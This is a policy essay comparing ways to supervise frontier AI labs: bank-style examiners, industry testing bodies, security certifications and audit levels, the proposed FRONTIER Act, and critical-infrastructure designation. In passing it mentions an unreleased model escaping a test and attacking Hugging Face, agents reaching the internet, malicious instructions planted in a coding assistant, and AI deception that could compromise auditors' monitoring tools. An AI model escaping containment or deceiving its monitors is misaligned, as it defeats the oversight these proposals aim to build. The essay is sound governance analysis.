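Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, to designate the major AI and cloud providers. The Treasury designated the four cloud companies in July. On 17 November it added the investment manager BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg, and three firms that supply payment or trading technology: Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. That makes nine, and the government expects the total to stay small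 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is mainly an AI lab, so the Treasury has acted on only the cloud half of the committee's request. Some of the nine sell labs' models through their clouds, but that does not put the labs under oversight.

Designation would usefully require a lab to map the systems and suppliers behind the service it sells to banks, and to test whether the service could survive a severe but plausible disruption. The lab would have to report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected financial firms, control changes to the service, and plan for an orderly end to it. The last two duties address complaints that banks already have about labs, which change their models at short notice and, in the case of Fable 5, withdrew one within hours. If Anthropic had been designated, it would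 still have had to obey the government's order, but it would have needed a plan for helping banks cope with the loss.

The regime's limits matter more for the hazard argument. National Law Review stresses that the oversight covers only the systemic services a company provides to finance, not its wider operations. If the regime were applied to a lab, the lab's other work would probably fall outside it.

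| What goes wrong at a designated lab | Would the oversight cover it? |
|---|---|
| The model that banks use stops responding | Yes |
| Somebody tampers with that model | Yes |
| A spy copies that model's weights | Partly, because regulators can examine the service's defences, but the theft does not interrupt the service |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test and attacks a stranger | Only if the test shares systems with the service to banks |
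| Hospitals lose access to the model | No |

The attack on Hugging Face falls in the fourth row, so British regulators overseeing OpenAI's service to banks might have had nothing to examine. That limit is reasonable, because Parliament created the regime to protect the financial system. Designation answers the reliance argument well, at least for banks, but another supervisor would have to oversee the rest of the lab.

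### Proposals to supervise labs directly

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper that circulated in November 2026, proposes placing examiners inside the labs. It compares them to federal overseers of large financial institutions and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. Federal agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI models, with safeguards for each level, and publish it within six months. The examiners would then check that labs have the safeguards their models require. This order makes sense because, without a standard, examiners could only report their opinions.

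*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, develops a similar idea in more detail. Its proposal would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards and judge whether each lab's safety framework meets them. Each lab would name an officer responsible for its framework, much as a British bank does for its technology, and a standing team like the Federal Reserve's would examine the lab's practices.

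The group also published *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional year at a lab under these rules. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works at the lab every day and gets the results of its internal tests and records of who raised which concern with whom. Because they are on site, they notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two. A separate team of government specialists normally has 30 days to test each new model before the lab may use it internally. In the story, the specialists find that a model is better at hacking than the lab thought. The chief examiner sends a letter with her findings, and the lab has seven days to reply with a plan. Meanwhile, the lab stops using the model because its own framework requires that.

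The scenario is tidy because its writer also wrote the lab's response. A real lab might dispute the result, or argue that a month's delay would let a competitor take the lead. The blueprint's five risk areas cover what a model can do, from helping with weapons to escaping control, but they leave out the theft of model weights. A bank examiner would start by asking who has access to the vault. Congress would need to add security to the standards before these examiners could supervise it properly.

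Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body in July 2026. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, the labs would fund the body, and a board with a majority of independent experts would run it. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, the government could require models to pass them before deployment in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. But FINRA has authority because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. Hassabis's body would start without that authority. It would also test models shortly before release, which is too late to protect the weights during the months of training and internal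 use.

Amodei wants a government agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve the design of a new airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. The new agency would have legal power to block unsafe models. In its June framework, Anthropic also called for fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

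The bill that Anthropic later took to Congress is more cautious. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab. They would have 72 hours to report a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. A judge could act if a model was about to help someone release a biological weapon. Bank regulators can order a repair without proving that harm is imminent, but a judge under this bill probably could not act on the inspector's report about access to the weights, because nobody could show that a theft was imminent.

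Labs have started to admit outside evaluators before any law requires it. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with staff from four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics found it much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

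| | Who checks | Who pays or chooses | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Government staff | Government chooses, and banks often pay through fees | Records, systems and staff | Order repairs, fine the bank, remove managers |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Government staff inside the lab, and separate model testers | Government | Internal tests, records and unreleased models | Require the lab to meet federal standards, with emergency orders in extreme cases |
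| Hassabis's body | Industry-funded experts | Labs pay, under a mostly independent board | Models up to 30 days before release | Nothing binding at first, later perhaps a required pass |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | Labs may pay, whatever the result | The lab and its models, periodically | Report danger to the Commerce Department, which can go to a judge |
| OpenAI's programme | Four outside organisations | OpenAI chooses | Selected models and tools, and approved staff | Advise and report |

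None of the proposals is law. Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test labs' products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several efforts in the House, including a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that would add audits of labs that use AI to build new AI. The new majorities make a law more likely, but President Trump may refuse to sign one.

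### Access and expertise

Access is the easiest of these things to fix by law. Bank examiners don't need a bank's permission to speak to a junior engineer. OpenAI's assessors may have to tell the company before they talk substantively with an employee it hasn't approved, which will discourage employees who want to report that a manager ignored a warning. Six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff had seen agents getting online. An examiner who could read internal messages might have come across that.

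GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that cover, among other things, how a lab monitors its own agents and what permissions it gives them. The failures of 2026 were in similar areas.

Labs can fairly object that each outsider with deep access gives spies another person to bribe or impersonate. Examiners would be attractive targets because they would know the weaknesses of a lab and perhaps of its competitors. But they can check who is able to copy the weights without having that ability themselves. They can work on the lab's own machines, have read-only access to logs, and undergo the same background checks as the lab's most trusted staff.

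Expertise is harder to supply. The US government's centre for testing AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The US centre could hardly staff a team of 12 in every lab. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving the examining agency dedicated funding and special authority over pay. Private evaluators already employ some of the experts a government would need, which is the best argument for the FINRA-style body and for Anthropic's bill.

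The shortage of qualified people is less serious for security than for judging how dangerous a model is. Only a few hundred people may know how to draw out a new model's full hacking ability, but thousands can check whether a company has isolated a network or closed former employees' accounts. Bank regulators, defence agencies and security firms already employ them. To start quickly, a government could send these people into labs first and leave the harder judgements about models to specialists.

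### Whether supervisors would side with the labs

The main objection to bank-style supervision is capture, where a regulator gradually comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. An examiner who spends years inside one company makes friends there, depends on its staff for information, and may hope to work for it one day. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what it had done wrong before the financial crisis. He reported that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks and too reluctant to voice their worries.

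The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after a flight-control system that regulators had not fully understood pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. An AI agency that lacked experts would also be tempted to let the labs do its checking.

Labs may be more likely than banks to capture their supervisors. There are few labs, they pay far more than any government, and most of the people who understand their models work for them or used to. If examiners hope to work for the labs they examine, a bank-style regime might produce little except reassuring reports. It could even do harm, because customers and legislators who trusted the reports would stop asking questions.

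Governments have found partial remedies for examiners growing too close to the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear plant and moves them after seven years at most. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave their agency. The separate testing team in the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint is another sensible precaution, because its members would compare all the labs and would not be based at any of them. An examiner who had become friendly with a lab's staff would find it hard to overlook a weakness that the testing team was likely to discover.

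Industry funding need not ruin Hassabis's proposed body, since the OCC lives on fees from the banks it supervises. The greater danger is that a firm can take its fees elsewhere. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a smaller agency that was also funded by fees and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. Anthropic's bill would forbid labs to pay evaluators according to the result, but a lab that can choose its evaluator could still replace a strict one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims now rest entirely on companies' own tests and on assessors the companies select. In the last phase of the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan, each lab would have two private examiners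 for each kind of risk, and the government would assign one of them.

A government agency also has a problem with independence, because politicians can put pressure on it. Two former officials told Associated Press that staff at the US testing centre now report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Some people think that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money and influence. But a president who wants American labs to stay ahead might prefer not to hear that one of them is insecure, and a president who dislikes a particular lab might be eager to hear that it is. A private body would still be exposed to some political pressure. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan would leave the government's export control powers in place, so the government could still have shut down Fable 5.

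Publishing more would help against both kinds of pressure. GovAI's researchers want evaluators inside labs to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, whereas bank examiners publish almost nothing about individual banks. As a compromise, a supervisor could publish how many serious weaknesses it has found at each lab and how long they have stayed open, and keep the details secret until the lab has fixed them. Attackers would learn very little from this, but outsiders could see whether a lab was failing to act on the findings or its supervisor was neglecting to examine it.

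### Whether they would act

Even an independent supervisor may not use its powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. The bank failed because of a run rather than a hack, but supervisors could just as easily let a security weakness go unfixed.

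Automatic consequences make this less likely. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint, a lab's framework must state in advance when the lab will stop developing or using a model, so examiners only have to enforce an existing rule. If no rule covers a danger, named senior officials could order an immediate halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This process is far more predictable than the order against Fable 5.

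A supervisor needs the power to make a lab fix a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone. Hassabis's voluntary stage most clearly fails to meet this requirement. In TechCentral's account, one critic, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, said that without penalties a test result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". The argument for a voluntary body is that it can start work within months, while Congress may take years to create an agency, and that a later law could build on its tests. That is a good reason to set one up, provided that nobody mistakes it for supervision.

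## Certificates and independent audits in the manner of cloud providers

A hospital that rents computers from Amazon cannot send its own engineers to inspect Amazon's data centres. The big cloud providers have too many customers to let each one in, so they pay independent assessors to examine their security, and they show customers the results. AI labs that sell to businesses do the same.

### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

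A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security measures. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria in five groups: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A provider can leave out availability and still get a clean report without the auditor checking whether it practises restoring its backups.

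The criteria are broad. One requires a company to limit access to people who need it, but the company decides how. The accountants judge whether its chosen measures are suitable. For a "Type 2" report, they also test whether the measures worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. They might pick 25 software updates from that period and check whether somebody approved each one. A company can fail a few tests and still get a clean opinion, so a careful customer reads the test results, which the report lists. Customers normally have to promise to keep the report confidential, and they expect a new one every year.

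ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. It requires an organisation to identify its risks, choose measures against them, check that they work and correct what doesn't. The organisation may omit any of the standard's 93 listed measures if it can justify doing so. An accredited certification body reads the documents, then interviews staff and checks samples, and the organisation passes or fails. A certificate states which parts of the organisation it covers and lasts three years, with a shorter check at least once a year. It is evidence that those parts manage security in an orderly way, but not of how hard they would be to break into.

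FedRAMP is stricter because the buyer, the US government, sets the terms. The government chooses the security measures from a NIST catalogue, with about 400 for its High standard. An accredited assessor, whom the provider hires, tests the measures, scans for flaws and tries to break in. Traditionally, a federal agency then reads the results and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. The provider must send in scans every month and be reassessed every year, and an agency can withdraw its approval. In 2025 the programme began a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence.

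### What the assessors don't examine

Certificates and independent audits cover a defined system, and the company has a lot of influence over what that system includes. Suppose a lab asks for a SOC 2 report on the service it sells to businesses. The accountants find that the lab protects customers' messages, approves software changes properly and closes the accounts of people who leave, so they issue a clean opinion. They don't examine the separate cluster of computers where the lab trains its models and where 300 researchers can copy the weights.

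| System | Did the accountants examine it? | What an intruder could take |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts and messages | Yes | Customers' data |
| Servers that answer customers | Yes | A copy of the model on sale |
| Research storage | No | The master copy of the same model |
| Training cluster | No | The next model |
| Test machines | No | Little, but an agent could escape from them |

The accountants examined the copy of the model on sale but not the other copy, and a thief needs only one. Everything in their report may be true, but they did not conclude that the weights are safe, as a customer who sees "SOC 2" on the lab's website might assume. Brundage and colleagues warn of this mismatch between a well-defended product and exposed weight storage, and note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

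A lab could choose a wider boundary for certification. An ISO 27001 certificate can cover a whole organisation, including its research, so it matters what a lab's certificate covers.

By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. OpenAI said its SOC 2 report covered its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Google sells its models to businesses largely through Google Cloud, which has SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP approvals. Anthropic also has a certificate under ISO 42001, a newer standard that covers how a company governs its AI work but does not test whether a thief could take the weights. The public can't check how far the SOC 2 reports extend into the labs' research systems, because the reports are confidential.

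Federal agencies first got Anthropic's models through Amazon's and Google's approved clouds, and OpenAI's through Microsoft's. In those cases the FedRAMP approval was for the cloud company's service. It is good evidence about the security of the copy of Claude on Amazon's government servers, but not about the security of Anthropic's own research systems.

### When a lab rents its computers

Most labs are cloud customers, and cloud providers divide the work of security with their customers. Amazon guards the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps one customer's work apart from another's. The lab decides who can log in, what they can read and who holds the encryption keys. Amazon's certificates don't cover a lab's decision to let hundreds of employees copy the weights. Capital One was an Amazon customer in 2019 when a hacker stole its data through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured.

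When a bank uses the lab's model, security depends on the bank as well as the lab and its cloud provider. A SOC 2 report lists the suppliers whose work the accountants left out, often including the cloud provider. It also lists what customers must do themselves, such as removing former employees' access. So the bank needs to read the cloud provider's report as well as the lab's, and then check that it has done its own part. If a bank employee accidentally publishes the bank's key to the lab's API, an intruder can use it even though neither supplier has done anything wrong.

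Some of the strongest protections for model weights need the lab and the cloud provider to work together. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and a lab cannot install that hardware by itself in a provider's data centre. An auditor who visited only the lab would have to take the lab's word that the hardware was installed.

### Making a certificate a condition of sale

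Federal policy directs agencies to use cloud services that have FedRAMP approval, so a cloud company that wants their business has little choice but to get approved, even though no law requires it.

For years the Pentagon let its contractors declare for themselves that they met NIST SP 800-171, which covers sensitive but unclassified information and is included in RAND's SL3. Audits found that many did not. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been phasing in a requirement that many of these contractors hold a certificate from an independent assessor to win contracts. Misrepresenting security to a government buyer is also risky. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had done so to win federal contracts.

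Brundage and colleagues want governments to use their purchasing rules to require audits of AI labs, with the strictest standards for uses such as health and defence. This is attractive because a government can set many of its own purchasing terms without waiting for a new law.

Buyers' security requirements, though, usually cover only what they buy. The Pentagon's scheme covers the systems that handle its information, and FedRAMP covers the service that agencies use. A lab could satisfy both without changing its training cluster. To meet the hazard argument, a government would have to refuse to buy anything from a lab until auditors had examined every place where the lab keeps weights. A lab that earned little from the government might decline, and an agency that badly wanted the best model might be tempted to waive the condition.

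### Graded audits of whole companies

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole company, including unreleased models, computing hardware and how managers make decisions. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. RAND's security levels (SLs) instead describe how well a lab is protected, so an AAL-3 audit could find that a lab is only at SL2.

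| Level | What the auditors get | Estimated cost | Expected to be possible | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months with one system, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Anything the lab conceals |
| AAL-2 | Months with several systems, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in places they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
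| AAL-3 | Years, with the right to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | Deception that compromises their monitoring tools |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

The costs are loose estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment in new methods.

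At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the lab tells them on trust. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the lab's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At AAL-3, they can also look for secret training runs by comparing the lab's records with the computing power it used.

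Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every lab now and AAL-2 soon for those closest to the state of the art. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI's new programme for outside evaluators would partly fall short of AAL-2 if its critics are right that two of the four organisations cannot talk to the company's employees.

The findings would also expire sooner than an ISO 27001 certificate, which lasts three years. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. Auditors might review a lab's management once or twice a year, look again after each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. This seems a clear improvement, since a lab may release several models in three years.

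### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make audits compulsory. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its duties increase with size. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that not every developer should face the same rules.

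| | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework, follow it and have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

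The audits apply only to companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A lab that spent $12 billion on research and sold nothing would therefore be exempt, however dangerous its models. This exemption makes sense under the reliance argument but not under the hazard argument.

The compliance auditor checks whether a large lab follows its own framework. Unlike California's law, the bill tells the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which must cover the protection of unpublished weights. The department could use these requirements to stop a lab from promising only SL2. The bill would also close the gap in California's incident reporting by requiring labs to report the theft of weights within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt.

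For very large labs, a licensed "independent verification organisation" judges whether the framework and the lab's practices are good enough. It reports at least every six months, to the lab and the department at the same time, so the lab cannot withhold bad findings from the department. It must cover models that the lab uses only internally.

The department must revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier misled the department about its methods, failed to follow them in a way that matters, lost its independence from the AI industry or let its methods become obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if a model the verifier verified turns out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab failed to make.

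The bill has not become law. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The main dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party audits, which might rule out more laws like Illinois's. It exempts state purchasing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so a state could still require an audit as a customer.

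On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text ten days later. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. They may also face a competing bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure.

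### Two California bills

In 2025 California legislators introduced two bills about the people who check AI. One of them, AB 1405, proposed a public register in which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. A register would make it easier to find auditors and to notice the bad ones, but enrolling would not show that an auditor did good work.

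The more ambitious SB 813, in its original form, would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given the developer of a certified model some protection in court if the model hurt somebody. That protection would give labs a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme, but if the certificate were weak, it would still protect the lab in court and leave outsiders bearing more of the loss. Amodei thinks complying with audit rules should not protect a company from liability, which avoids this problem, but his approach depends on a law that makes audits compulsory.

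### Criteria and competence

An audit's value depends on its criteria, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies how strong a lab's defences must be. The FRONTIER Act's standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could apply this standard to the same lab and reach opposite conclusions. Each verifier would propose its own tests, and the Commerce Department would approve them when it granted the licence.

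Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of licensing, welcomed the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. It argued that AI changes faster than legislation and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. This is persuasive for tests of what a model can do, which may be out of date within months, but less so for security. Counting the people who can copy a file is as easy as it was ten years ago, and a regulator could set a limit on that number that every verifier had to apply.

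Hardly anyone has audited an AI lab in this depth, so auditors' competence is also in doubt, although security is the easiest part to staff, as it is with examiners. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on carrying out California's SB 53, concludes that even California will need to strengthen its supply of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues reply that no single firm has to know everything, because a lead auditor can hire specialists in hacking or biology as long as it takes responsibility for the result. The FRONTIER Act would allow this too, and would give the market time to grow, because the largest labs would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed the first one able to take on work.

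### What the auditors see

Auditors, like examiners inside a lab, would be attractive targets for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in the lab's offices or on equipment the lab monitors, and that only some of the team see the most sensitive material. They think auditors should count it against a lab if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to disclose any important limit on what it saw.

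These answers work only when the auditors know what the lab has refused to show them. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-2 audit could miss a system that the lab has hidden and the auditors have never heard of. So for the next few years, audits will be much better at finding carelessness than fraud.

That would still be very useful. Anthropic did not know that its contractor's test machines had an open internet connection. If the audit covered contractors, an auditor who checked whether those machines were isolated could have found the connection in an afternoon.

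### Who pays the auditor

The company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement that can fail badly, as it has in other industries. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years.

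Brundage and colleagues trace such failures to auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a few leading labs, so any firm that specialised in auditing them would start in that position. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors find other sources of income, disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at the labs. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Congress set up after Enron to inspect accounting firms. From AAL-3 upwards, somebody other than the lab would have to pay for the audit.

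The FRONTIER Act would limit some conflicts of interest between labs and the firms that check them. A lab could not make a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither could have a financial stake in the other. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, but the lab would still choose which verifier to hire.

The threat of losing its licence would give a verifier a strong incentive to report every weakness it can think of, because it would keep the licence if it had already reported a problem and recommended an adequate fix. The lab might get a long list with the serious items buried in it, but that is better than not being told about them.

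Fathom describes the verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes. That accountability would come almost entirely from the licence, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. If there are only two or three verifiers, the department may hesitate to close one down. A defender of this protection could say that no firm would take the job if one disaster might bankrupt it.

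### Acting on a bad result

When a cloud provider gets a bad audit report, its customers can switch to another provider, and a federal agency can withdraw its approval. This works for weaknesses that threaten customers, but it works poorly for a training cluster because the people a stolen model might hurt are mostly not the lab's customers and so can't put pressure on it by leaving.

The FRONTIER Act has a tighter procedure. The lab has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report within 30 days of receiving it.

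Suppose a verifier reports that several hundred employees can copy the weights, and the lab replies that it will deal with this after the next release. The verifier can declare the reply inadequate. The bill would fine a lab up to $1 million a day for denying the verifier access or failing to reply, but would not directly fine it for rejecting a recommendation. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order only if a catastrophe was imminent, which would be as hard to show as under Anthropic's bill. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps early.

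The outcome would be different if the department's minimum requirements limited how many people could copy the weights. The lab would have to include that limit in its framework and follow it, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day it failed to do so. After 40 days, the fines could exceed the $40 million a year that the lab in the earlier example saves by skipping a security measure.

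## Critical infrastructure designation and mandatory minimum rules

In the United States, designating an industry as critical infrastructure mostly entitles it to government help. Power companies can be fined more than $1 million a day for breaking minimum security rules, but those rules come from a separate law, and a designated industry without such a law may have hardly any security duties. People who want rules like the power companies' for AI labs often call on the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which may not be enough on its own.

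### The definition and the four-part test

US law defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety". Congress adopted this definition in 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

The definition fits the reliance argument better than the hazard argument, because the theft of a lab's weights causes neither incapacity nor destruction. The government does count chemical plants and nuclear reactors as critical infrastructure, partly because of what they could release, so it could probably stretch the definition to cover a dangerous model. But a lab with no customers would have a good argument against that reading.

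The government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water and financial services. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates their protection, has proposed a test for adding another. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, which calls for an AI sector, lists the four conditions:

1. The sector provides a common function to the economy, government or society.
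2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and policies do not adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

Labs share a common function, because they all build general-purpose models for others to use. But Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a much bigger sector that also includes data centres, chip factories and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Chip factories and labs depend on each other but have different functions, and data centres already belong to the information technology sector. A sector of labs alone would be more coherent, though it would have only a few members.

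It is much less clear that disrupting the labs would be debilitating. The group's evidence mostly shows that people use AI, not that they couldn't work without it. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI at least several times a week. It also cites Iran's March 2026 attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which shows that states see such buildings as targets, but Amazon's data centres do far more than run AI models.

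Its best example is a tampering incident from July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. The attacker altered the software around the model, not the model itself, but a tampered model could spread harm just as widely.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that dependence is growing quickly. They compare this to utilities connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which has exposed those systems to attacks ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in when it fails. If they are right, labs may well meet this condition in a few years. For now, the British survey and the suspension of Fable 5 suggest that customers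 could cope with an outage at one lab.

No federal law sets a minimum level of security for AI labs, which is part of the case for designating them as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that AI faces unusual threats, including the theft of weights and imitation by rivals. But designation would not by itself set a minimum. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, the gap in federal law would shrink and this part of the case for designation would weaken.

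Labs would probably benefit from coordination too. Anthropic looked for its own breaches only after reading about OpenAI's, and a private channel for warnings might have revealed them sooner. But labs don't need designation to get such a channel. A CISA official was already discussing plans for an AI information-sharing centre in February 2026, according to CyberScoop.

### Space systems and the bioeconomy

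A sector can have a strong case under these conditions and still not be designated. CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy, which includes biotechnology, under the same test. In 2024 President Biden kept the existing 16 sectors and added neither. Officials said that space was already part of too many sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough.

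Space is the harder case for supporters of an AI sector. Losing navigation satellites would disrupt shipping, aviation and phone networks, so space meets the debilitating-harm condition more clearly than AI does. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that existing agencies already regulated space systems, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. This does not address the officials' reason, since AI is spreading through other sectors just as satellites did. A better reply is that information technology and communications each have their own sector, even though every sector uses computers and phones.

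The group has a better answer to the comparison with the bioeconomy. It argues that chipmakers and drug companies also lose secrets to spies, but few industries make products that a thief can copy in full and immediately use against other people.

### What designation does and does not bring

Designation gives an industry services such as help responding to attacks, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge, according to CyberScoop. It also gives the industry a lead agency to coordinate with. None of this requires companies to adopt security measures such as encryption, so designation alone would be a weak regulatory tool. In September, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary in SC Media, called for designation but warned against using it as a "regulatory hammer".

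Colonial Pipeline was part of a designated sector in May 2021, when criminals locked its billing systems with ransomware. The company shut down a pipeline that supplies much of the East Coast's fuel. At the time, the government's cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary. Water is also a designated sector. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but three states sued and the agency withdrew the instruction.

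Designation can still lead to duties if Congress passes a law that covers every sector, as it did in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Once CISA's rule takes effect, companies will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

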